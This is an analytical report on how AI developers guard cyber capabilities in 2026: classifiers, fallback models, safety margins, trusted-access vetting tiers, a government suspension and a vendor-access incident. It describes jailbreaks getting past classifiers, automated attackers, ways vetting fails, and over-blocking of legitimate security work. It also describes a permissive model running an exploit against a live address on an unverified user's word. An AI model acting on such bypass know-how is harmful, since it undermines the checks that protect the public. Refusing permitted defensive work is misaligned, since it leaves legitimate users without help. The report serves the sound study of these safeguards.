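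For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic uses a probe to screen all traffic. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, which is a language model, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic based this design on its earlier constitutional classifiers, named after a written set of rules about what to allow and block. Developers turn these rules into training examples for the classifier. For cybersecurity, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, reworked them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and added attacks produced by automated systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works by itself, because it expects widespread abuse to take that form.

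OpenAI's arrangement for Astra is similar. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on cybersecurity or biology, and a slower reasoning model examines them. In higher-risk settings, another classifier reads Astra's activations while it answers. If this classifier detects signs that the answer will be harmful, the system pauses the answer until a separate check clears or blocks it. OpenAI has to retrain the activation classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

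Instead of refusing a flagged request, an AI developer can pass it to a less capable model, an approach called fallback. OpenAI did this in its coding tool Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors send high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. At first the checks applied to whole accounts, so a user whose work looked suspicious could lose access to the newer model until they verified their identity. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, so that a mistaken flag would affect only that request.

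Fallback makes false positives less disruptive, but it also limits what blocking can achieve. Anthropic sends flagged Fable 5 requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and it found that with this fallback, Fable 5 performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. An attacker can still get any help that Opus 4.8 provides, so the classifiers restrict only the capabilities that Fable 5 has beyond those of Opus 4.8.

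### The threshold and the safety margin

A classifier typically scores how likely each request is to be harmful, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones.

Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests about cybersecurity in a day, and 100 of them come from people who intend harm. At a high threshold, the classifier might stop 80 of the 100 and also block 1% of the legitimate requests, or 999. At a lower threshold, it might stop 98 of the harmful requests but block 10% of the legitimate ones, or 9,990. Lowering the threshold would therefore stop 18 more harmful requests and block 8,991 more legitimate ones, about 500 for each additional harmful request stopped. These numbers are invented, but a similar imbalance is likely wherever legitimate users greatly outnumber attackers.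 Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how much damage a single missed request could do. The developer needs a more accurate classifier to reduce both kinds of error at once.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably benign. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the safety margin and explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it includes many low-risk tasks. Anthropic's examples of low-risk tasks are scanning publicly accessible systems and testing encryption protocols for research.

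The margin also provides some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behavior, and a user who gets slightly past the boundary will probably reach only harmless material, because the boundary lies well short of the dangerous material. A universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of harmful requests, would defeat the margin and give the user access to the dangerous material too.

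### One model, two sets of safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, and work on building frontier AI models. Mythos 5 went without the cyber safeguards, and only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defenders of critical software.

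This arrangement let Anthropic sell the model's other abilities to everyone before it could precisely separate good cyber requests from bad ones. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the remaining sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

The 5% figure counts every fallback in every area, including the correct ones, so it isn't an error rate. It is also an average over all customers, which would hide differences between groups of users. A penetration tester might trigger a classifier in most sessions, while a novelist may never trigger one.

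### What testers found

Anthropic first ran its standard cyber tests on Fable 5 without trying to evade the safeguards, and the classifiers kept the model from making any progress. This suggests the safeguards work against people who openly ask for help with an attack. The attempts to break the safeguards are more informative, because a skilled attacker would disguise the request.

At launch, Anthropic announced that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. According to its system card, participants in the public part of the competition made about 100,000 attempts, which the company equates to roughly 1,000 hours of effort. They were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5, and found two jailbreaks, each for a single, fairly simple task. In a smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself, none of the 2,000 submissions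 succeeded. Anthropic concedes that participants couldn't automate their attacks heavily or rewind a conversation after a block, which real attackers might be able to do.

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours, they found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, though they couldn't reliably get it to complete one, and they were still working on this when the model went on sale. The institute cautioned that the results were interim and that the hours it spent don't measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models.

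Another outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests, even when they included any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. This is compatible with the institute's result, because published jailbreaks had stopped working but experts could still develop new ones. For example, the testing firm Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox after spending five days adapting an approach it had developed against an earlier version.

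Anthropic also built an automated attacker and gave it up to 400 turns per task to get each model to complete a set of short offensive tasks. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, and on 5% with Fable 5. The tasks were mostly simple, and older models could do all of them, so failures reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of capability.

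These results fit a longer trend. According to Computer Weekly, the UK institute reported in December 2025 that it could get past every system it had tested, but that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive model generations. Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to withstand only several days of continuous attack by top experts. A government agency or a well-funded criminal group could keep up an attack for that long. Anthropic is counting on the delay to make attackers visible, so that it can detect a jailbreak before anyone uses it at scale.

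### The June 2026 suspension

Three days after the release, on June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government cited national security in its letter but gave no details of the concern.

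The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, had written code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Several of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest models.

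Most of what is publicly known about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in showing that the finding was minor. Anthropic's account has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). She thought the researchers had received the kind of help that defenders need from every AI model.

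The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, the White House AI adviser. He wrote on X that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return to general release, as quoted in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, Sacks also said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. The Executive Brief also cites a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for that suspicion was unclear. If the suspicion was correct, the government had a reason to act regardless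 of how serious Amazon's examples were.

Anthropic's tests with weaker models show that the answers Amazon obtained gave an attacker hardly any uplift. The tests don't by themselves show that the same technique would fail on harder targets, and a government could reasonably worry that it might work there. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed none of the model's unique capabilities. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but this too is Anthropic's account.

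The government lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision on X, according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a retrained classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies to one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a new one. The retrained classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

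By Anthropic's own analysis, the change added little security. The company considered the newly blocked behavior routine defensive work, and flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. The retraining may still have been worthwhile for Anthropic because it got the company's product back, but programmers who had nothing to do with the dispute now have more of their requests blocked.

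### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the trouble in June was that the company and the government had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four aspects:

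| Aspect | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

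Assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level. If the score for capability gain is zero, the assessment ends at CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique uncovered a critical, unknown flaw in widely used software, because the total score would understate the danger.

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could reproduce everything in the Amazon report, the finding would probably score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. The scale would then support Anthropic's position in the dispute. Measuring danger by uplift is still sensible, but a company that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to grade them leniently. Independent assessors would help, as would a rule for which other models to test and how hard to try with them, since the capability gain score depends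 on both.

A shared scale would still be an improvement on June, when officials had no standard for deciding whether a finding justified withdrawing a product. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

### What a refusal score measures

In the same post, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence intervals in the system card are 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

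But the gap probably exaggerates how much safer Astra is. OpenAI had other AI models write the test prompts and instructed them to get past earlier GPT models. Prompts that succeed against an older model are more likely to end up in such a collection, which lowers that model's score. OpenAI warns that the low scores don't represent performance on real traffic. The company took half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra hadn't merely learned to recognize familiar attacks.

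The test also covers only refusal training, because OpenAI switched off the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the model in production. It therefore doesn't show how often a jailbreak would succeed against the product. If refusal training were the only safeguard, 91.5% would be less safe than it sounds. About one prompt in twelve got through, so if each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need only eight attempts for roughly even odds. Real attempts are not independent, and attackers learn from their failures. OpenAI therefore also runs a test in which the attacker adapts over several turns and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

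A model could score 100% on a refusal test by refusing everything. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, compared with 79.8% for the larger GPT-6 Sol, but the company notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, including legitimate requests. When Anthropic tested cyber requests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more legitimate ones. A refusal score therefore needs to be read alongside the share of legitimate requests that the model declines.

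### Legitimate work that gets blocked

Security workers complained about Fable 5 soon after its release. One practitioner told SecurityBrief UK that terms central to routine defensive work, such as "CVEs" (standard catalog entries for known vulnerabilities), often triggered the fallback to Opus 4.8. The same person mistook Anthropic's 5% figure for a false-positive rate and reported seeing far more false alarms than that. The complaint about everyday security terms doesn't depend on this mistake, but it is one team's impression, without published counts.

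After trying for about 20 hours to get Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards to produce ransomware, the testing firm 10a Labs concluded instead that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of an operation and not just to risky keywords. Both accounts could be accurate, because a classifier that recognizes patterns well may still react to a few security terms if the developer has set a wide safety margin.

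OpenAI tested how much its safeguards interfere with legitimate security work by giving Astra a range of useful defensive tasks. Without special access, the model completed 2.4% of the tasks that involved creating a proof-of-concept exploit and 7.4% of those that involved imitating an attack. It completed most of both kinds for users in Daybreak, OpenAI's program for vetted defenders, so it was capable of the work. The blocks are largely intentional, since OpenAI reserves such work for people it has checked. Even so, a volunteer maintainer without special access usually won't get a proof of concept to confirm that a reported flaw is real.

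Blocking requests can also affect people outside security. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity, including long tasks the model carries out alone.

The blogger thezvi defends broad blocking in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that Anthropic could not have offered the public a Fable 5 with hardly any false alarms. Without the strict classifiers, he argues, customers would have had to use Opus for everything instead of in only 5% of sessions. This is persuasive for most customers, who got a better model for nearly all their work, but less so for security workers, who got it for everything except their own field.

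Developers can narrow a broad block later, as Anthropic did in biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026, the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85% in its testing, so most of the earlier fallbacks had involved requests that the company was willing to answer two months later. Users could now ask about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

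The cyber classifiers have improved too, though less clearly. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, even though the company widened the safety margin because the new model was more capable. Anthropic defines false positives here as uses the classifier isn't intended to block, so the comparison may leave out requests that fall within the margin. Security workers who make such requests may not notice an improvement.

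Narrowing the block was probably easier in biology because many harmless biology questions are about different subjects from the dangerous ones. A question about a cholesterol test has little in common with one about modifying a virus. Some cybersecurity questions, such as how to set up a firewall, are also easy to separate from dangerous ones, but questions about finding vulnerabilities and writing proofs of concept are not.

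### What the text of a request leaves out

A classifier can't use requests to tell users apart when the requests are identical. Suppose 100 people ask for a proof of concept for the same flaw in the same words, and 99 of them maintain the software while one wants to rob its users. The system can help all 100 or block all 100. More training data and a better classifier won't change this, and moving the threshold only determines whether the system helps the attacker or refuses the 99 maintainers.

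The other requests in a conversation can help a model judge whether a request is dangerous. Somebody who has spent an hour fixing bugs in a project looks less suspicious than somebody who starts by asking how to avoid detection. But users write that context themselves, and an attacker can lie about having a client's permission. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the two models' system card, singles out accepting unverifiable claims of authorization as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. A model that rejected all such claims would also turn away honest penetration testers.

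Attackers can also split a harmful task across conversations so that no single one reveals its purpose. OpenAI's threat analysis for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. A classifier that examines one conversation at a time might judge every step correctly and still miss the attack.

Blocking works best where hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask, as with ransomware, and where a delay of hours or days is enough to discourage an attacker. For tasks that both defenders and attackers perform, the developer has to look outside the conversation for evidence that the user has permission, such as a contract with the system's owner or a job on the owner's security team.

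## Vetting who may use the strongest capabilities

A trusted-access program collects such evidence before the conversation begins. People apply, the developer checks who they are and what work they do, and those approved get capabilities or permissions that the public doesn't. They may get an ordinary model with looser safeguards around it, or a permissive model, which the developer has trained to refuse less. OpenAI and Anthropic both built programs like this in 2026, and by December both had several tiers.

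### From application to withdrawal

Two hypothetical applicants show how the process works. The first is a volunteer who maintains an open-source library and wants proof-of-concept exploits for the flaws people report to her. The second is a ten-person penetration-testing firm.

The volunteer applies for Daybreak Blue, the OpenAI tier open to individuals. She must be an adult with a paid plan and register at least one hardware security key, a small device she needs to sign in. Her password stops working, so nobody can get in by stealing it. She then proves her identity. Early in the program, this meant a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed, as Willison noted in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), a blog post about an OpenAI announcement of the same name. Completing every step doesn't guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the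 risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

The firm applies for Red Team Access, the middle tier of Anthropic's program. It gives its legal name, address and registration number, and must show that it does security testing. An accreditation for such testing would be enough, as would a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. If it has neither, Anthropic asks for a business registration at least a year old, public information about the firm's services, two testers with recognized certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past twelve months. A LinkedIn profile usually doesn't count as evidence. The firm must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its employees' devices and restricts outgoing network connections.

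Anthropic aims to answer these applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. If the firm already qualifies for the lowest tier, it can use that tier while it waits. The firm needs further approval to do work for clients. Under the usual arrangement, clients don't prompt the model themselves and receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed.

Under both companies' rules, approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI also forbids customers from reselling or sharing their access. In its coding app, the model refuses less often only after the user turns that setting on.

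Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI can revoke an individual's approval when the account no longer has a qualifying hardware key, so the volunteer could lose access without doing anything suspicious. She would then have to verify her identity again and reapply, and she might not be approved.

### OpenAI's program from February to December 2026

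OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Verified users could do security work with fewer interruptions, and security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only program.

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the program was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer requests, for customers in the highest tiers. The model could help analyze compiled programs without their source code, which is useful because most commercial software and most malware reaches defenders in compiled form. US government agencies could not use it at first, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program*.

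GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses two requests to show how the levels of access differed. A user first asked for a proof of concept for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to run it on. The user then asked for the exploit to be run against a live internet address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber did so. OpenAI did not expect the new model to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, because it was trained mainly to be more willing to help.

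In August, OpenAI divided the program, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates at all the leading developers at the time. Daybreak Blue removed the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol for approved users but left the model's refusal training in place. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to perform better on some specialized tasks.

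OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version went along with a set of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains or bypassing a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

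Blue made almost no difference here because the model itself refused what the classifiers would have blocked. The test leaves out malware analysis and incident response, for which OpenAI recommends Blue, so it doesn't show that Blue is useless. It also measures willingness rather than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another OpenAI test, which measures how well a model finds and reports vulnerabilities. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes too short.

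In November came GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to Red customers that it has approved separately for that model. At the end of the month, according to OpenAI, the tiers looked like this:

| Access | What it unlocks | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | General models with normal safeguards | No application needed |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general models | Individuals and organizations |
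| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on Astra and the GPT-6.2 models as well, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber | Organizations |
| Daybreak Red with separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber | Organizations already in Red |

Between August and November, it became harder for individuals to get the newest models with reduced safeguards. When Blue started, it loosened the safeguards on Astra's immediate predecessor. By the end of November, a researcher working alone faced the same safeguards as the general public on Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 models. Blue users could get reduced refusals on Astra only inside a workspace that OpenAI had approved for Red.

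### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's three tiers

By contrast, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on April 7, gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers got a similar model. It began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic added around 150 more in June, as Tolomia reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). The new partners came from more than 15 countries and had to meet strict security requirements before getting access, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026).

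Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it could not yet open the model to everyone because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards that were both strong and precise enough. A week after the expansion, it released Fable 5 with classifiers that were strong but deliberately imprecise. Security teams outside Glasswing could apply to a separate verification program, but it covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models.

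Anthropic merged the two programs on October 6. The new Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and each includes the Mythos models:

- Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users each.
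- Specialized Access is for organizations that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks, with up to 25 users each. Anthropic vets every member together with the US government, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and the Glasswing partners moved into this tier.

*Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage attack exercises, with five attempts at each under each tier's safeguards. Without verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The model was the same throughout, so the difference between 0 and 34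 completions came from the safeguards, which Anthropic sets according to what it believes about the user.

Google took a smaller step earlier. In April 2025, it offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, to selected organizations and professionals for research.

### What vetting adds to a request

Vetting can help when a developer receives 100 identical requests for a proof of concept, 99 from maintainers and one from a thief. If 60 of the maintainers have registered with the developer and can point to years of work on the project, the developer can help those 60 and refuse the other 40 requests. This turns away 39 honest people, far fewer than the 99 it would turn away by refusing everyone, and probably the thief too.

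A thief could also apply for access, but would have to submit identity documents and invent a record of defensive work. Anyone who passes has something to lose, and investigators have a name to start from if they trace an attack to the account. By contrast, an anonymous user blocked by a classifier can open another account and try again.

Vetting also makes strict safeguards for the public easier to defend, because they do less damage when the penetration testers they block have another way to get their work done. Jared Atkinson, technology chief of the security firm SpecterOps, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished in under a day work that earlier models had not resolved in weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, so his example does not show how common such gains are.

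Before these programs began, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) for "differential access", meaning that developers should shape who gets advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. The approaches it describes range from promoting wide access to managing it to denying it by default, with tighter rules for riskier capabilities. Even the tightest rules would give defenders priority, because attackers will eventually obtain similar capabilities and defenders need time to prepare.

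That argument depends on defenders using the time well. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA, and Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher because it surveyed only some partners. But a vulnerability stays dangerous until someone patches it and users install the patch. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws reported by then had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check its claims. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. If he is right, Glasswing gave its partners less of a head start than Anthropic supposed.

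### Who decides who counts as a defender

OpenAI wrote in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification, and wanted to automate the decisions over time. This is partly an objection to programs like the early Glasswing, in which a company picks its partners. The company will tend to favor large, well-known organizations, while a small hospital with the same software and fewer staff may never hear of the program.

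The criteria that are easiest to check by computer reveal the least about an applicant's intentions. A passport check treats every applicant alike and can handle thousands a day, but people with malicious intentions can pass it too. To judge whether a firm really does defensive work, someone has to read its contracts and reports. A developer will want that judgment most for the most dangerous capabilities.

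OpenAI decides organization by organization who may use GPT-6 Cyber, and it considers how much an applicant could contribute to cybersecurity, a subjective criterion. Its support staff cannot override a failed identity verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI still decides centrally who may use its most dangerous models, but far more people can get into the lower tier than could join Glasswing.

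Anthropic publishes more detailed requirements, so applicants can see roughly where they stand. The US government takes part in vetting for the highest tier, and it may know things about an applicant that a company cannot find out. But this means the operator of a European or Asian power grid needs a foreign government's cooperation to test its own defenses with the model, and that government can have political reasons to refuse.

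### The Mythos Preview incident

Glasswing's short list reportedly failed to keep unauthorized users out on its first day. On April 7, 2026, as Anthropic was announcing Claude Mythos Preview, a small group gained access to the model through an outside vendor's environment. Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later and described the group as members of a private online forum who had kept using the model since then. The group said it had not used the model for hacking.

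Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a third-party vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had reached beyond that environment or affected its own systems. How many people had used the model, who they were and what they had asked it to do remained unconfirmed. The group said it had avoided hacking, but it had an obvious motive to say so.

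The incident exposes a weakness in vetting, whatever the group did. Anthropic had chosen about 50 organizations with great care, but outsiders could get in through the vendor, which was part of Anthropic's own supply chain, without any of those organizations breaking a rule. A list of approved partners therefore omits some of the places from which access can leak, including the developer's contractors and cloud providers and the partners' contractors.

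The harm may well have been small. The users reached the model through somebody else's system and had no copy of it, so Anthropic could cut off their access once it found out. But people who were just curious about unreleased models apparently got in within hours, and a criminal group or an intelligence service would have had a stronger motive and more money.

### Other ways vetting fails

A thief who takes over a vetted account can do everything its owner can. Hardware keys make this much harder, since they don't work on the fake login pages that thieves use to collect passwords. Software that calls a model automatically often uses an API key instead, a long string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. Anthropic limits API keys in Defense Access to seven days, and it announced that it would stop accepting long-lived keys altogether on December 15, 2026. OpenAI requires GPT-6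 Cyber customers to register the network addresses from which they connect. These measures do little against an intruder who already controls a defender's computer, because the requests then come from a registered address with valid credentials. Security firms already attract such intruders, and access to a permissive model gives criminals another reason to attack them.

Insiders already have access, so they don't need to steal it. When Anthropic approves an organization, it relies on that organization to choose the individual users. Background checks can reveal a criminal record but not an employee's plan to commit a first crime. The limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the number of people who could abuse that access. Anthropic also asks applicants to attest to their security controls, and it largely has to trust what they say about measures it can't observe, such as background checks.

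Contractors make it harder to tell whom an organization's approval covers. A bank may bring in a testing firm for three weeks, but approving the bank does not vet the firm's staff. Anthropic says the testing firm should apply in its own name. This works if both sides follow the rule, but the bank's employees may find it quicker to give the testers an account.

Approval also becomes outdated, because a company checks an applicant once and the person's circumstances then change. A researcher may fall into debt, or quarrel with an employer and keep the login. Permission to test a particular system usually ends with the contract, while the account used for the testing remains open. Someone who was entirely honest on the application can abuse the access a year later.

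Even a perfect identity check doesn't show what the user intends to do. In OpenAI's example from May, GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted a request to run an exploit against a live address, though nothing in the request showed who owned that address. Because OpenAI had vetted the user, the model accepted the user's word in place of evidence about the target. A developer could ask for proof of permission for every test, but this would be slow for a firm with dozens of clients, and a user could forge the proof.

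Checks also cover only what the company thought to ask. When the US government ordered Anthropic to shut out foreigners in June 2026, the company could not tell its users' nationalities in real time. The checks can also fail. OpenAI corrected a technical error in its verification process in the autumn and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It acknowledged the mistake as its own, but those users had to apply again under the requirements then in force.

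### Defenders without credentials

Every requirement that makes fraud harder also excludes some honest people. A seventeen-year-old who finds flaws in his school's software is too young for Daybreak, and a researcher in a country where OpenAI doesn't offer the program cannot join. A testing firm founded six months ago can't show a year-old registration, so it cannot qualify for Red Team Access unless it has an accreditation, full membership in the main association of incident response teams, or credit for a published flaw.

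People who work alone face the firmest barrier because neither OpenAI's Red tier nor Anthropic's Red Team Access accepts individual applications. Yet independent researchers find and report many serious vulnerabilities. The rule is understandable, since an organization can supervise its staff and has contracts and a reputation to lose. But it makes access depend on employment, and a skilled volunteer may be more trustworthy than the newest hire at a large consultancy.

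Some researchers also complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays this complaint from TechCrunch's reporting. The researchers have a point where open models are good enough for the job. For tasks that only the strongest models can do, a researcher who gets slightly less help may still be better off than if everyone had full access.

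Both companies subsidize defenders who couldn't otherwise pay. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organizations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to request support. Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. But a maintainer with credits still can't get the access tier she needs if she lacks the required evidence.

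Developers can also give people the results of a powerful model without letting them talk to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning service in which Mythos 5 examines a customer's code and returns a list of vulnerabilities with suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access because a malicious user cannot steer the model. Security companies can build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way, so a hospital could benefit from the model through a tool it already uses.

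This is probably the most promising way to reach defenders who will never pass a vetting process, but it works best for routine jobs with a predictable result. A researcher investigating an unfamiliar kind of flaw needs to ask follow-up questions and try things out. Anthropic also intends the service for code that customers own, so it would still have to establish who owns the code.

### A short list or a long one

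A simple calculation shows how the risk grows with the number of approved organizations. Suppose a developer admits 150 organizations, the number Anthropic added to Glasswing in June, and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking its access to somebody who shouldn't have it. The 1% is invented. If the leaks are independent, the chance that a given organization gets through the year without one is 0.99, and the chance that all 150 do is 0.99 multiplied by itself 150 times:

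1 − 0.99^150 ≈ 0.78

If each of the 150 organizations has a 1% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 78%. With the original 50 partners it would be about 39%, and with 1,000 a leak would be practically certain. To bring the risk for 150 organizations down to 10%, each could have a yearly chance of only about 0.07%, or one in 1,400, which few companies could promise for any of their passwords.

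The assumption that leaks are independent is doubtful, because if many partners rely on the same vendor, their leaks will tend to happen together. A year without any leak is then more likely than the formula gives, but a year with leaks is much worse. The calculation also treats all leaks alike, although an employee's curious friend who uses an account for one evening does less damage than a criminal group that uses it for months.

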